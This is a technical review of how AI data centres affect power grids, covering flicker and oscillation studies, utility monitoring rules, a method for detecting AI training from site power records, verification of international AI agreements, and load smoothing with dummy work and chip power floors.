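In *Analysis of Flicker Caused by Large Electronic Loads in Weak Power Grids*, Jiménez-Ortega, Santoso and Arritt (2026) calculated much higher scores for a hypothetical AI site. They scaled up NERC's recording of a job starting on a 50 MW block to represent a 400 MW data centre, whose power jumps from about 48 to 228 MW in 250 milliseconds and then fluctuates. They had no data on the frequencies of those fluctuations, so they ran a two-minute simulation for each of six frequency bands between 0.5 and 36 Hz, adding random variation within that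 band.

The simulation was repeated for a basic grid, for one with an extra 75 MW generator and for one with a 75 MW solar plant instead. Pst was measured near the data centre and at a stronger point further away. The table gives four of the six bands.

| Place and grid | Short-circuit capacity (MVA) | 0.5–6 Hz | 6–12 Hz | 12–18 Hz | 30–36 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further away, basic | 5,354 | 1.31 | 1.28 | 1.22 | 1.17 |
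| Further away, generator | 5,628 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Further away, solar | 5,441 | 1.31 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| Near, basic | 2,239 | 1.42 | 1.50 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| Near, generator | 2,534 | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.39 | 1.28 |
| Near, solar | 2,288 | 1.40 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.38 |

The highest values fall between 6 and 12 Hz in only three of the six rows, not consistently as stated in the abstract. At the stronger point, the slowest band has the highest value in two of the three grids. That band includes the usual rates of the training cycle, but it extends to 6 Hz, where the eye is already quite sensitive, so it doesn't isolate a one-second cycle.

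Short-circuit capacity does not explain all of the results either. The grid with the solar plant is slightly stronger than the basic one, yet it has more flicker in the 6–12 Hz band at both places. The plant's controls may have contributed.

In the basic grid, a load of the same size without the fluctuations still scored 0.80 at the stronger point and 0.83 near the data centre, perhaps because it started suddenly, so much of the score does not come from the fluctuations. Jiménez-Ortega and colleagues attribute 49–73% of the flicker near the data centre to the start. They calculate these shares from the cubes of the Pst values, which add up when the sources are independent. If the start's share is 64%, removing it would lower Pst by only 29%. One start also affects Pst more in a two-minute simulation than it would over the 10 minutes that the index normally covers.

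The paper's introductory formula for voltage changes divides the change in active power by the short-circuit capacity, without separating active from reactive power. For the example site, this would give 0.6% instead of 0.06%. The error does not affect the Pst values, which come from a circuit simulation that models resistance and reactance separately, but it would affect flicker estimates made by hand with the formula.

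### What phasor units pass and what they filter out

A phasor unit uses a filter to separate the mains wave from everything else on the line. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), a report from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, examines how this filter affects measurements of a varying load. If a load makes the voltage rise and fall at 10 Hz, two weak waves appear alongside the 60 Hz wave, at 50 and 70 Hz. The further these waves are from 60 Hz, the more the filter weakens them, and the smaller the variation appears in the readings.

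A one-second training cycle produces its main sidebands at 59 and 61 Hz, well within the filter's range. The international standard for phasor units requires the faster-responding class to stay within 3% error for variations at up to 2 Hz, and the more selective class for variations at up to 5 Hz. Reporting 60 times a second instead of 30 does not raise these guaranteed limits.

Chatterjee and colleagues also tested a commercial unit in the laboratory. It fully reproduced a 5 Hz variation, but at 60 reports a second it lost 9% of an 8 Hz variation. At 27 Hz it lost 72% in the faster class and nearly everything in the more selective one. A phasor unit should therefore record the training cycle almost perfectly but would weaken the fastest part of an arc furnace's variation.

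Power-quality monitors, by contrast, miss slow variation when they analyse frequencies. Their standard method uses a 200-millisecond window, which separates components only if they are at least 5 Hz apart. A load that swings once a second produces components at 59 and 61 Hz, and these merge with the 60 Hz mains wave. Furnace variation above about 5 Hz appears as interharmonics. A utility that stored only harmonics and interharmonics would therefore have a fair record of a furnace but almost none of a training cycle.

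Instruments that store the raw waveform avoid both problems, but recording three voltages and three currents at 960 samples a second produces about 500 million numbers a day. Chatterjee and colleagues say that systems that record continuously are starting to appear despite this volume of data.

### Oscillations traced to data centres

The most detailed public case began in July 2025, when a 230 kV line in Virginia went out of service. Dominion's control room then began receiving overload alarms from another line, where power was swinging by 10–15 MW. The alarms came and went because the telemetry sampled the swing at different points. The outage looked like the cause, since a weakened grid can make equipment controls oscillate.

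Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior and the Need for Long Term Data Analysis*, describe how Dominion's engineers found the real source from phasor data. The swings repeated at 0.4 Hz, with harmonics, and were mainly in active power. The engineers compared the strength of this pattern on each line in the area, and it stood out on one of the two feeds to a 100 MW data centre. The pattern was absent from the other feed because the customer had moved its load to the first feed that month.

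This did not prove that the data centre was the source, because the line supplying the area carried almost the same swing. The engineers compared the timing of the power and voltage changes at both places, which indicated that the data centre was driving the variation. A 24-hour record showed that the data centre's power had been cycling before the line failed, had paused shortly before the failure and then resumed. The outage had only forced the whole flow onto one line. The generators at the nearest power station, a 700 MW plant, hardly responded.

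Dominion also had about a year of phasor data from the site, and the pattern of oscillation kept changing. A 0.7 Hz oscillation ran from mid-June to early September 2024 and did not recur. The 0.4 Hz oscillation appeared nearly a year after the site started up, and the most common one was at 0.2 Hz. Each lasted at least several days. For this longer study, the engineers averaged the current magnitude over intervals long enough to make the data manageable but short enough to show variations below 1 Hz.

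A large training job would fit these observations. The rates lie within or close to the range that Choukse and colleagues recorded, active power dominates, and changing the job would change the rhythm. However, Mishra and colleagues do not identify the workload, and swings of 10–15% of the site's rating are smaller than most estimates for training. Several jobs on one site, a job that used only part of the site, or some other periodic computation could explain the smaller swings.

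The second case, in Texas, had a different cause. In October 2024, ERCOT saw power oscillations as a large cryptocurrency mine changed its load. A phasor unit reporting 30 times a second measured a swing of 25 MW peak to peak at about 7.5 Hz. A fault recorder there, taking 20 samples per mains cycle, measured 50 MW at about 23 Hz. According to Chatterjee and colleagues, the phasor unit had filtered out half the swing and reported the rest at a false frequency, because a 23 Hz variation reported 30 times a second looks like one at 7 Hz.

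*Reliability Impacts of Large Loads* (Shamseldein, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers confirmed the source by reducing the mine's load, after which the oscillation shrank considerably. It puts the swing at about 37 MW. In a presentation on ERCOT's large loads, Yazdanpanah (2025) reproduced the event in a simulation and also gave the swing as about 50 MW from peak to peak. The 37 MW figure may describe a different moment or place.

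Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the Texas oscillation to the mine's power electronics and their controls, not to a cycle in its computing. They give the same explanation for an earlier 14.7 Hz voltage oscillation at Dominion. Shamseldein and colleagues report that the Dominion oscillation grew in an area with many data centres after local hydroelectric generation fell and left the grid weaker. Neither event is evidence of training, so an analyst should not assume that every regular oscillation from a data centre reflects what its chips are doing.

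### What utilities have to record

Rules for monitoring large loads were still developing in late 2026. The most direct request in North America came in a NERC alert of 4 May 2026, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. It asks transmission owners to install fault recorders for large computing loads or to get access to the customer's own. The recorders should run continuously at a lower resolution and save high-resolution data when triggered. Utilities had to report their progress by 3 August, but NERC states that the alert is not mandatory and that ignoring it carries no penalty.

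The alert leaves the sampling rate, triggers and retention period to be decided for each site, and refers utilities to existing standards such as PRC-002. A utility that followed PRC-002 would have data sampled fast enough to show a training cycle, but might keep only ten days of it. Dominion's minimum for power-quality monitors is 90 days, and its year of phasor data from one data centre shows that a utility can keep much more.

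The alert also tells grid planners to collect information on each site's use, including the proportions of AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and ordinary computing. This gives utilities a simpler way to learn what a site does, and they would then need their instruments only to check the declared use. A change from mining to AI training would count as a reason to repeat the grid studies.

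NERC is drafting binding standards for computational loads, one of which, CLO-003-1, covers disturbance monitoring. *Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) opened the drafts for comment until 18 September. *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) set December 2026 as the target for NERC's board to adopt the new requirements. In the United States, federal regulators must then approve a standard before it becomes enforceable.

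The new standards would cover only some data centres. In August, NERC (2026) proposed to register sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more. These thresholds are higher than the 20 MW and 60 kV mentioned in the May alert. The Hawesville data centre, at 482 MW and 161 kV, would meet both.

In Texas, ERCOT has adopted a rule on how large computing loads must behave during disturbances, according to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*. Under the proposal that ERCOT engineer Patrick Gravois presented at NERC's *Emerging Large Loads Technical Conference* (2026), a site would have two seconds after the voltage recovered to return to 90% of its previous consumption. ERCOT requires telemetry from large loads every 10 seconds, which is too infrequent to show whether a site met that limit.

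Individual utilities have gone further. Dominion told the same conference that it had power-quality meters at the connection points of 51 data centres. Its instruments at transmission substations could not show how each data centre had behaved. It now requires such a meter on every feed that could supply a customer, because data centres move load between feeds, as the one in the July 2025 case did. ESIG's *Large Load Disturbance Events* also calls for high-resolution metering at each facility. Xcel Energy, which serves Colorado, lists both phasor units and power-quality meters among the equipment for new large loads.

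Some utilities are also setting limits on how far a load's power may swing. Long Island's utility measures compliance from waveforms with at least 600 samples a second and does not accept phasor data. In a simulation by Chatterjee and colleagues, a phasor unit's filter reduced a 20 Hz swing of 4.8 MW to below the utility's 3.5 MW limit, so the phasor data would have missed the violation. For a 1 Hz swing, waveform and phasor measurements gave practically identical results.

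## Detecting the training cycle in a site's power record

Dominion's engineers found their 0.4 Hz oscillation because alarms had already shown them which part of the grid to check. Anyone monitoring many sites would need a test that works without such a prompt and gives a yes or no by a fixed rule. The most detailed published test for whole-site power is from Kimpson and colleagues (October 2026). They had no measured record from a large training site, so they developed and tested their method on simulated records.

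### The simulated sites

The test distinguishes between two explanations for a five-minute power record. Either the site is running mostly inference, as its operator has declared, or a large training run has replaced that inference. In both cases, eight small training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background.

To make the iteration rate in Ko and Zhu's model drift, Kimpson and colleagues multiply it by a factor *g*, which changes a little with each iteration *i*:

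*gᵢ* − 1 = 0.98 × (*gᵢ*₋₁ − 1) + *εᵢ*,

where *εᵢ* is a small random number. The factor wanders away from 1 and gradually returns, so a slow spell typically lasts for about 50 iterations. They measure this drift by its standard deviation and try values from 0 to 1.5 Hz. At 0.4 Hz, a run that averages one iteration a second often speeds up to 1.4 or slows to 0.6. That is already a badly disturbed run, and 1.5 Hz goes well beyond the slowdowns of tens of percent that faulty hardware causes.

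Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues created their own simulated inference load. Its power averages about half of the peak and varies randomly around that level, with a standard deviation of 40% of the peak and variation at all frequencies between 0.1 and 4 Hz. They deliberately made this load noisy, so it behaves like one large serving system rather than thousands of independent servers, whose variations would partly cancel. At the frequencies that matter for the test, the simulated inference varies more than the training does, but no single frequency stands out in it.

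### Following a rhythm that drifts

A steady rhythm produces one tall, narrow peak in the spectrum of the whole record. If the rhythm drifts, the peak spreads over many frequencies until it no longer stands out. Analysts can still find a drifting rhythm by looking for it in short pieces of the record and then joining the results. Engineers developed this method for passive sonar, and physicists also use it to search for gravitational waves.

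The program starts by making a spectrogram. It cuts the five minutes into 36 frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, and calculates how strong each frequency is in each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies that are 1/16 Hz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency bins.

It then compares each bin with the others in the same frame. If *S* is the strength of bin *k* in frame *j*, measured as power in the spectrum, the contrast score is

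*L* = ln(*S* / median *S* in frame *j*).

A typical bin scores about 0, and one 100 times as strong as the median scores 4.6. A general rise in the site's power does not look like a rhythm, because it affects the whole frame. The score also does not measure the size of the rhythm's power swings in megawatts.

Finally, the program looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one bin in each. The path's score is

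*V* = (1/36) × [sum of *L* along the path − number of bins the path moves up or down].

Every move to a neighbouring bin subtracts one point from a path's score, so a path can follow a real drift but gains little by moving to random bright spots. The Viterbi algorithm, which gives the method its name, finds the best of about 10⁴⁹ possible paths without trying them all. At each frame it keeps only the best path into each of the 23 bins, because the best way onward from a bin does not depend on how the path got there.

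For the example site, the path would stay in the 1 Hz bin throughout. In one simulated run with 0.4 Hz of drift, the path followed the rhythm across most of the search range. Even a record with no rhythm has a best path, so the test needs a threshold. Kimpson and colleagues set it at the score that only 1% of simulated inference sites exceed, about 0.91. Their example inference record scored 0.73.

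### How often the test finds training

At that threshold, the Viterbi tracker found nearly every training run with up to 0.4 Hz of drift, 99% at 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz. A simpler test that looks for a fixed peak found 98% of runs with no drift, but only 59% at 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. Another standard test, which requires the rhythm to stay perfectly regular for the whole five minutes, never found more than 3% of runs.

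Kimpson and colleagues also calculated a near-optimal benchmark using the exact average spectra of both kinds of site, which no real verifier would know. The benchmark detected every run, so the tracker misses at most 4% of the runs that could be detected from a power record. The simpler test would probably be good enough for a healthy run whose speed changes only by the 1–2% that temperature causes. The tracker does better on runs that slow chips or congested links keep disturbing.

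The study also simulated operators who tried to hide their training. Most of their methods failed, and the one that often worked needed at least 93% more computing to train an equally good small model.

### What the meter has to record

The tracker needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The detection rate fell to 33% with one reading a second, and to 32% when the meter reported 20 times a second but averaged each reading over a full second.

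At two readings a second, rhythms faster than 1 Hz appear only as slower aliases. The tracker can still find these because the simulated meter doesn't filter them out. A meter that filtered them out sharply would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range. When equipment between the chips and the meter suppressed at least 90% of the variation around 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, the detection rate fell to between 45% and 63%. A battery large enough to flatten the load would prevent detection.

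Most of the data utilities store does not meet these conditions. Interval meters and 10-second telemetry are far too slow, as are the 3-second and 10-minute values from a power-quality monitor. The same monitor's 200-millisecond values are fast enough, at five readings a second, and phasor units report much faster than necessary. A fault recorder also samples fast enough, but a half-second triggered record is shorter than one training cycle, so the recorder would help only if it ran continuously.

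The record must also contain active power or current, without a break, for at least five minutes. Storage is not a serious obstacle, since one power reading every 200 milliseconds, at four bytes each, takes about 1.7 megabytes a day. But under NERC's alert, each utility chooses its own rate of continuous recording, and records with only one reading a second would be of little use for this test.

Some training runs could go undetected even with a suitable meter because their cycle, such as a ten-second iteration, is too slow for the search range. The tracker might still follow the harmonics of such a cycle. Kimpson and colleagues say that a verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. However, longer frames would blur a rhythm that drifts quickly.

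### A rhythm is not proof of training

The tracker responds to any lasting rhythm in its search range. To see how much this matters, Kimpson and colleagues gave the verifier more to work with. They calculated eight features of each record, including the Viterbi score and the average shape of the cycle, and tried three ways of classifying a site from its power. All three separated training from ordinary inference perfectly. They then tried them on five loads that were not training:

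- a program that carries out every step of training and then throws the result away
- a program that calculates gradients but never updates a model
- an unrelated calculation that repeats with a similar cycle
- a power controller that oscillates at 0.4 Hz
- inference requests that arrive in regular bursts.

Every method classed all five as training at least 97% of the time. Better statistics would not help distinguish training from a load with exactly the same power pattern, because the record would show no difference between them.

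An honest operator is unlikely to run a fake training job, so the controller and the regular requests are the more practical worries. Offline inference can produce a rhythm, and so can a group of servers that only reads prompts under constant load. Physicists searching for gravitational waves face a similar problem, and they keep a list of the rhythms their own instruments produce. Kimpson and colleagues suggest a similar list for each data centre, but the verifier would need access to the site's hardware to compile it.

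Noise in the simulated inference load may hide another source of false alarms. Each small job in the simulated background uses only 1.25% of the peak computing power, and the inference noise masks its rhythm. By a rough calculation from the study's settings, inference at a real site with a few thousand independent servers would be smooth enough for the rhythm of a single small fine-tuning job to stand out. The tracker could then flag a permitted job that uses about 1% of the site's power. A utility could avoid this by also requiring a minimum power swing in megawatts, which the contrast score does not measure.

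### Would a furnace or a potline confuse the test?

Kimpson and colleagues did not test their method on a smelter or an arc furnace, and nobody else appears to have published such a test. A rough estimate is possible for a furnace.

Suppose that a furnace's active power varies irregularly with a standard deviation of 10 MW. Its variance is then 100 MW². If this is spread evenly from 0 to 5 Hz, each bin contains

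100 MW² × (1/16 Hz) / 5 Hz = 1.25 MW².

The example site's 1 Hz wave has an amplitude of about 15.5 MW. The variance of a smooth wave is half the square of its amplitude, or about 119 MW² here. All of that variance falls in one frequency bin, where it is about 95 times as strong as the furnace noise, giving a contrast of 4.6. The training cycle would still be easy to find if a training cluster and a furnace shared one connection.

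Less favourable assumptions reduce the contrast. With the 10% random variation in timing that Ko and Zhu assume, the peak becomes about as wide as a bin, so the bin contains only half of the 119 MW² and the contrast falls to about 3.9. If the furnace varied by 30 MW instead of 10 MW, as it might in early melting, the noise would be nine times greater and the contrast would be about 1.7.

The assumed 5 Hz width is narrower than published descriptions suggest. *Connecting the arc furnace to the mains*, from the French engineering reference Techniques de l'Ingénieur, puts a furnace's rapid voltage variations between 0.5 and 25 Hz. *STATCOM-Based Flicker Mitigation in Electric Arc Furnace Systems* (2026) gives 1 to 25 Hz for visible flicker, a range set partly by the eye's sensitivity. Both ranges describe voltage variations, which depend mainly on reactive power, so they are only a rough guide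 to the frequency spread of active power.

*On the long-term correlations and multifractal properties* (2015) analysed about ten minutes of furnace current, recorded 1,920 times a second. Its power spectrum is of the raw current, so the 60 Hz wave and its harmonics dominate, and it does not settle how large the variation near 1 Hz is. Someone with those recordings could calculate that variation and replace the estimate with a measurement, at least for current.

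The table repeats the estimate for wider spectra, keeping the standard deviation at 10 MW. The sloping spectra are included because a furnace's slower variations are generally larger. The last column assumes that each slope continues down to the bottom of the search range.

| Assumed spectrum of the furnace | Noise in the 1 Hz bin | Training line compared with that noise | Noise in the lowest bin compared with the 1 Hz bin |
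|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 0–5 Hz | 1.25 MW² | 95 times | Equal |
| Even, 0.5–25 Hz | 0.26 MW² | 470 times | Equal |
| Falls as 1/*f*, 0.5–25 Hz | 1.6 MW² | 75 times | 3.2 times |
| Falls as 1/*f*², 0.5–25 Hz | 3.2 MW² | 37 times | 10 times |

The training line stays well above the noise in every row, but the last column suggests that a furnace alone could set off the alarm. The tracker compares each bin with the median of the whole range, so when the spectrum slopes downwards, the lowest bin always looks strong. A path that stayed in that bin would score about 0.9 on the 1/*f* spectrum and about 2 on the steeper one, and the search would probably find paths that score somewhat higher. The threshold of 0.91 comes from simulated inference, whose spectrum is flat across the range, so it would probably flag many furnaces as training.

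Comparing each frequency bin with its near neighbours should remove most of the false alarms, because a training cycle is strong relative to the bins on either side of it and a slope is not. Setting the threshold using real furnace records would also help. Neither remedy would fully prevent false alarms from a badly tuned electrode control, which can add a broad peak near 1 Hz.

Gas bubbles in a potline cause a power ripple of about 40 kW that lies partly within the search range, so a score that ignores the size of swings could produce false alarms. Requiring a swing of at least 1 MW would prevent this, and the example site's 30 MW swing would still be far above the minimum.

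### False alarms at 500 sites

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but each site produces 288 five-minute records a day. Suppose a verifier watched 500 sites and none of them was training. The expected number of flagged records would be

500 × 288 × 0.01 = 1,440 a day.

If the records were independent, about 94% of the sites would have at least one false alarm on any given day. If five of the sites were training and the tracker flagged every record from them, it would add 1,440 correct alarms a day, and about half of all alarms would still be false. The 1% false-alarm rate is uncertain, because Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold from 200 simulated records, two of which set off false alarms.

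A training run usually lasts for days or longer, so a verifier can wait for the evidence to build up. Kimpson and colleagues give each record a value *p*, the share of 5,000 simulated inference records that score at least as high. They convert this to

*e* = 1 / (2√*p*)

and multiply the *e* values together as the day goes on. The alarm sounds when the product passes 1,000. A middling record has a *p* of 0.5 and multiplies the product by 0.71, so an ordinary site's product tends to shrink. A record that beats all 5,000 multiplies it by about 35, and two of these at the start would be enough to raise the alarm within ten minutes.

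If the records are independent and the inference model is right, a site that is not training AI has at most a 0.1% chance of setting off this alarm, however long the verifier watches. Across 500 such sites, the expected number wrongly flagged is at most 0.5. In 2,000 simulated days of load without training, the alarm went off on three, a rate of 0.15% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%). At the top of that interval, about two of the 500 sites would be wrongly flagged within a day.

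These results all depend on ordinary load resembling the simulated inference. A site with a lasting rhythm of its own scores highly in record after record, so its false alarms don't average out, and the day-long test flags it with even greater confidence. If 2% of the 500 sites had a pump, controller or furnace with such a rhythm, the verifier would wrongly flag ten sites, and watching for longer would not clear them.

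Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the threshold from records of the monitored site known to contain no training. A new data centre in an old smelter may never have had a period known to be free of training. Its utility might still have fast-sampled records from the smelter, which could show that the load had changed but not what ordinary computing at the new site looks like.

### Who holds the meter

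Sensors closer to the chips can distinguish more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million samples a second. They separated training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy, largely because the step that updates the model draws less power and has a distinctive spectrum. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of the chips' own counters once a second and reached 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% false positives, but only 43–87% on the hardest disguised loads. The site's operator could also tamper with those counters. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded only the permitted work on one H200 and flagged anything that looked different.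 This caught at least 99.9% of five-second windows of training, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But an alarm means only that the work was undeclared, and a faulty reference recording can make the check miss training without any sign of a problem. All three methods need access to the chips or their servers, which a utility does not have.

The whole-site test needs less access, but Kimpson and colleagues still assume a verifier who installs the meter, chooses its specification and can detect tampering. A host utility already has a meter in the right place, outside the customer's control, but it may have no reason to look for training. Big Rivers, for example, needs to bill the Hawesville site correctly and keep its swings in demand from disturbing other customers, and it can do both without knowing what the chips are computing. The customer is also a large source of income,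 which the utility would not want to lose.

Another obstacle is that a utility recording power use to protect the grid does not automatically have the right to analyse the data for a regulator or hand it over. A court ended the Sacramento utility's data sharing with the police, for example. A law or a clause in the connection agreement could permit AI monitoring, and that might be enough within one country.

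A utility's power records would not be enough to verify an agreement between countries. A government that wanted to hide a training run could order its utilities to alter or withhold their records, especially if it owned the utilities. The other countries would then be relying on the government they were trying to check.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes sensors that both the verifier and the inspected country can trust. The countries would agree on one simple, public design, and the inspected country could take apart a random sample of the devices to look for hidden functions. The verifier would use suppliers it trusted and seal the sensors so that tampering would show. Inspectors would read the results on site, under supervision, much as nuclear inspectors do. The verifier could be the rival country or an independent body. Countries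 might trust an independent body more readily, but it would take longer to set up and would lack a major state's intelligence services.

Baker and colleagues would use these sensors mainly for what they call compute accounting. The operator declares its work, and the verifier checks the declaration by re-running samples of that work on trusted chips. The verifier then compares the declared total with an estimate of all the computing the site has done. They would classify a site as training or inference from its power draw only as a supplement, because this method is too coarse to enforce rules that allow some kinds of training and forbid others.

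Total computing is hard to estimate from power alone. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy per operation depends on the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's voltage, none of which a meter can measure. The same energy can therefore support very different amounts of work. By the paper's calculations from measurements on A100 chips, a power record might fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do at full speed in its declared number format. The figure can exceed 100% because a simpler format lets the chip do more operations a second. If the verifier can re-run the declared work under the same conditions, that figure falls to as little as 5.9%.

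The meter's position also affects the error. Baker and colleagues say that a few standard electricity meters could cover a whole data centre, but the verifier would have to subtract the power used by cooling, processors and network equipment. Measuring each chip would be more accurate but might require millions of devices, and one sensor per rack is a compromise between the two. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators. A gap between the utility meter's reading and the sum of the rack sensors, after allowing for cooling and losses, would suggest that the verifier had missed some equipment, but the utility's meter would not reveal a generator on the site.

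Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more doubtful about power measurements. They consider it "likely difficult" to classify a well-funded state's computing work from signals such as power consumption. They think classification would be more feasible if the operator gave the verifier temporary access to its code, which would provide correctly labelled examples from the same machines. They also propose restricting the data links between groups of chips, so that each group could still run models for users but could not take part efficiently in a large training run.

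Scher and Thiergart propose tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres. Few companies make advanced chips, whereas a covert site may be hard to spot, and several smaller sites can train one model together. Inspectors would count the chips at each declared location and install cameras to check that none left. If this worked, they would know that an old smelter's connection now fed AI chips because they had tracked the chips there. They would still need sensors, code access or limits on the data links to find out whether the chips were being used for training.

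## Smoothing the load with dummy work and power floors

Repeated power swings can damage grid equipment, so utilities have begun to limit them. Data-centre operators therefore have a reason to reduce the swings from AI training even if they aren't trying to hide it.

The danger depends on how fast the load swings. Choukse and colleagues say that regions joined by long lines can oscillate against each other below about 1 Hz, and that neighbouring power stations can do the same between 1 and 2.5 Hz. From about 7 Hz upwards, the heavy sections of a steam turbine can twist against one another on their shared shaft, which can wear it out or break it. In January 2019, an unstable generating unit in Florida swung by about 200 MW and set off oscillations that stopped only when the unit went out of service. A very large training job could swing by more than that unit did. NERC issued its May 2026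 alert after seeing large loads drop or oscillate within seconds, which left little or no time to respond.

### The limits

Ramp limits control how quickly a site may start, stop or move to a new power level, so that power stations have time to adjust their output. Separate limits on fast swings apply to the training cycle. The table draws on a survey in the *Large Load Technical Requirements Straw Proposal* (2026) from California ISO, which operates most of the state's grid, and on PSEG's *Performance Requirements for Large Loads Connected to the LIPA System* (2026), which sets the rules on Long Island.

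| Operator | Ramp limit | Limit on fast swings |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | 20 MW a minute | 10 MW within any 5 seconds (proposed) |
| American Transmission Company (upper Midwest) | 30 MW a minute, for changes above 50 MW | 25 MW within 5 seconds |
| Southwest Power Pool (central states) | Not listed | 25 MW within 5 seconds |
| Southern Company (south-east) | 20 MW a minute | 10 MW within 4 to 6 seconds, plus limits for separate frequency bands |
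| AESO (Alberta) | 10 MW a minute | Not listed |
| PSEG (Long Island) | 20 MW a minute | Amplitude of 10 MW at 0.1–5 Hz and 3.5 MW at 5–55 Hz |
| California ISO | 20 MW a minute, averaged over 10 minutes (proposed) | Still under development |

At 20 MW a minute, the example site would need five minutes to go from zero to 100 MW. In NERC's recording, demand rose by about 24 MW in a quarter of a second when a job started. At this rate, the same rise would have to take 72 seconds.

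ERCOT based its 10 MW figure on how much repeated twisting a generator's shaft can safely withstand indefinitely. According to ERCOT (2026), an occasional step of more than 10 MW would not break the rule, which targets loads that keep cycling. The June wording, which ERCOT's Zhang and Rose (2026) presented in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion*, counts only variation between 0.1 and 55 Hz.

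The example site would fail all of these limits on fast swings. Its 30 MW swing is three times ERCOT's limit. Its 1 Hz wave has an amplitude of 15.5 MW, above PSEG's Long Island limit of 10 MW, and its components up to 5 Hz add up to 33 MW, above PSEG's limit of 20 MW. If the operator cut the swing to 10 MW, the amplitude would fall to 5.2 MW and the total to 11 MW, and the site would meet both ERCOT's and PSEG's limits.

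Because these limits are set in megawatts rather than percentages, the largest sites have to smooth the most. A 10 MW swing is 10% of the example site's peak but only 2% of the contracted supply at Hawesville.

Gupta and Kekatos (2026), in *Designing Grid-Aware Dynamic Specifications for Large Data Center Loads*, call the existing limits sparse and largely inconsistent. For instance, a smooth 1 Hz wave that swings by 18 MW from peak to trough would meet the limit on Long Island but exceed the one in Texas. Their simulations of the western North American grid also suggest that no single limit suits every site, because the swing the grid can tolerate depends on where the load connects and how fast it cycles. National rules may narrow the differences. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, reports that federal regulators have ordered NERC to file standards for computational loads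 by 31 December 2026.

### Filling the gaps with dummy work

The quickest remedy is for the operator to give the chips dummy work while they wait for one another. Dummy work is computation done only to keep their power draw up, and it needs no new equipment.

Engineers were using dummy work to smooth training loads well before utilities wrote their limits. In *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) trace the problem to Meta's Llama 3 model, whose training on 24,000 H100 chips caused power fluctuations of tens of megawatts. Engineers added a dummy-work setting called "pytorch_no_powerplant_blowup" to the training software. The article's estimate for the energy cost of such work at gigawatt scale is tens of millions of dollars a year. Scaling up the example site gives a similar cost. Filling its gaps completely would raise its average from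 91 to 100 MW, so a site ten times as large would use an extra 90 MW, which costs about $32 million a year at $40 per megawatt-hour.

Microsoft's version, Firefly, runs beside the training job on every chip. Choukse and colleagues explain that it checks the chip's activity counters every millisecond and starts a series of matrix multiplications when activity falls. It can hold a chip at its full rated power. The counters show how busy the chip is but not which program is using it, so Firefly has to pause its own work regularly to check whether training has resumed.

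Firefly slows training by less than 5%, but it has other drawbacks. Reading the counters so often occupies many CPU cores. The dummy work shares part of the chip's software environment with the training job, so a fault in the dummy work can crash the training. On rented chips, the cloud company and its customer have to set the system up together and may have to retune it when the job changes. The dummy work also wastes electricity. Microsoft's engineers considered filling the gaps with a second real job instead, but saving and restoring its state each time would have taken too long.

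Oracle, which rents out large clusters, found a way to avoid Firefly's pauses, described in *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes*. Software sends the chip a stream of tiny test tasks and times them. A test task has to queue on a busy chip but finishes almost at once on an idle one, so the software can detect a change within about 5 milliseconds. Oracle reports very little loss of performance but gives no figure, and its published trace comes from an artificial workload. It considers even a 5% slowdown too much for a run that lasts hundreds of days. The test tasks measure how busy a chip is, not how many watts it draws, so the power during a filled gap may not match the power during training.

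The largest deployment with a first-hand account is Meta's. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Meta rejected dummy work that starts and stops on a signal, because it would have required rewriting much of the training software and the site's power monitoring was too slow to provide the signal. Instead, its dummy work runs all the time and gives way in any part of a chip where it begins to compete with training. It can draw nearly 800 W per chip, or about 66 MW across the cluster, and slows training by less than 3%.

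Ardestani and colleagues say that this "completely mitigated" the training pulses and show a power trace of the whole cluster as evidence. That may be true only at the resolution of the trace. Meta's system for collecting readings from its electrical equipment polls even critical devices at most once every 3 seconds, and a record made at that rate could look flat while a one-second cycle continued.

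### Power floors in the chip

Chip makers can also smooth the load in hardware, which reacts faster and doesn't compete with the training software. The GB200 lets an operator limit how fast a chip's power rises and falls. It also has a power floor, which is the minimum power the chip draws during a job, and a stop delay, which is how long the floor lasts after the work stops. When the delay ends, the power ramps down gradually.

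Choukse and colleagues tested the feature on real chips with an artificial load, then simulated its effect on their production trace. With the floor at 90% of rated power, the chips used 10.5% more energy. A lower floor would waste less energy but leave a larger swing in power.

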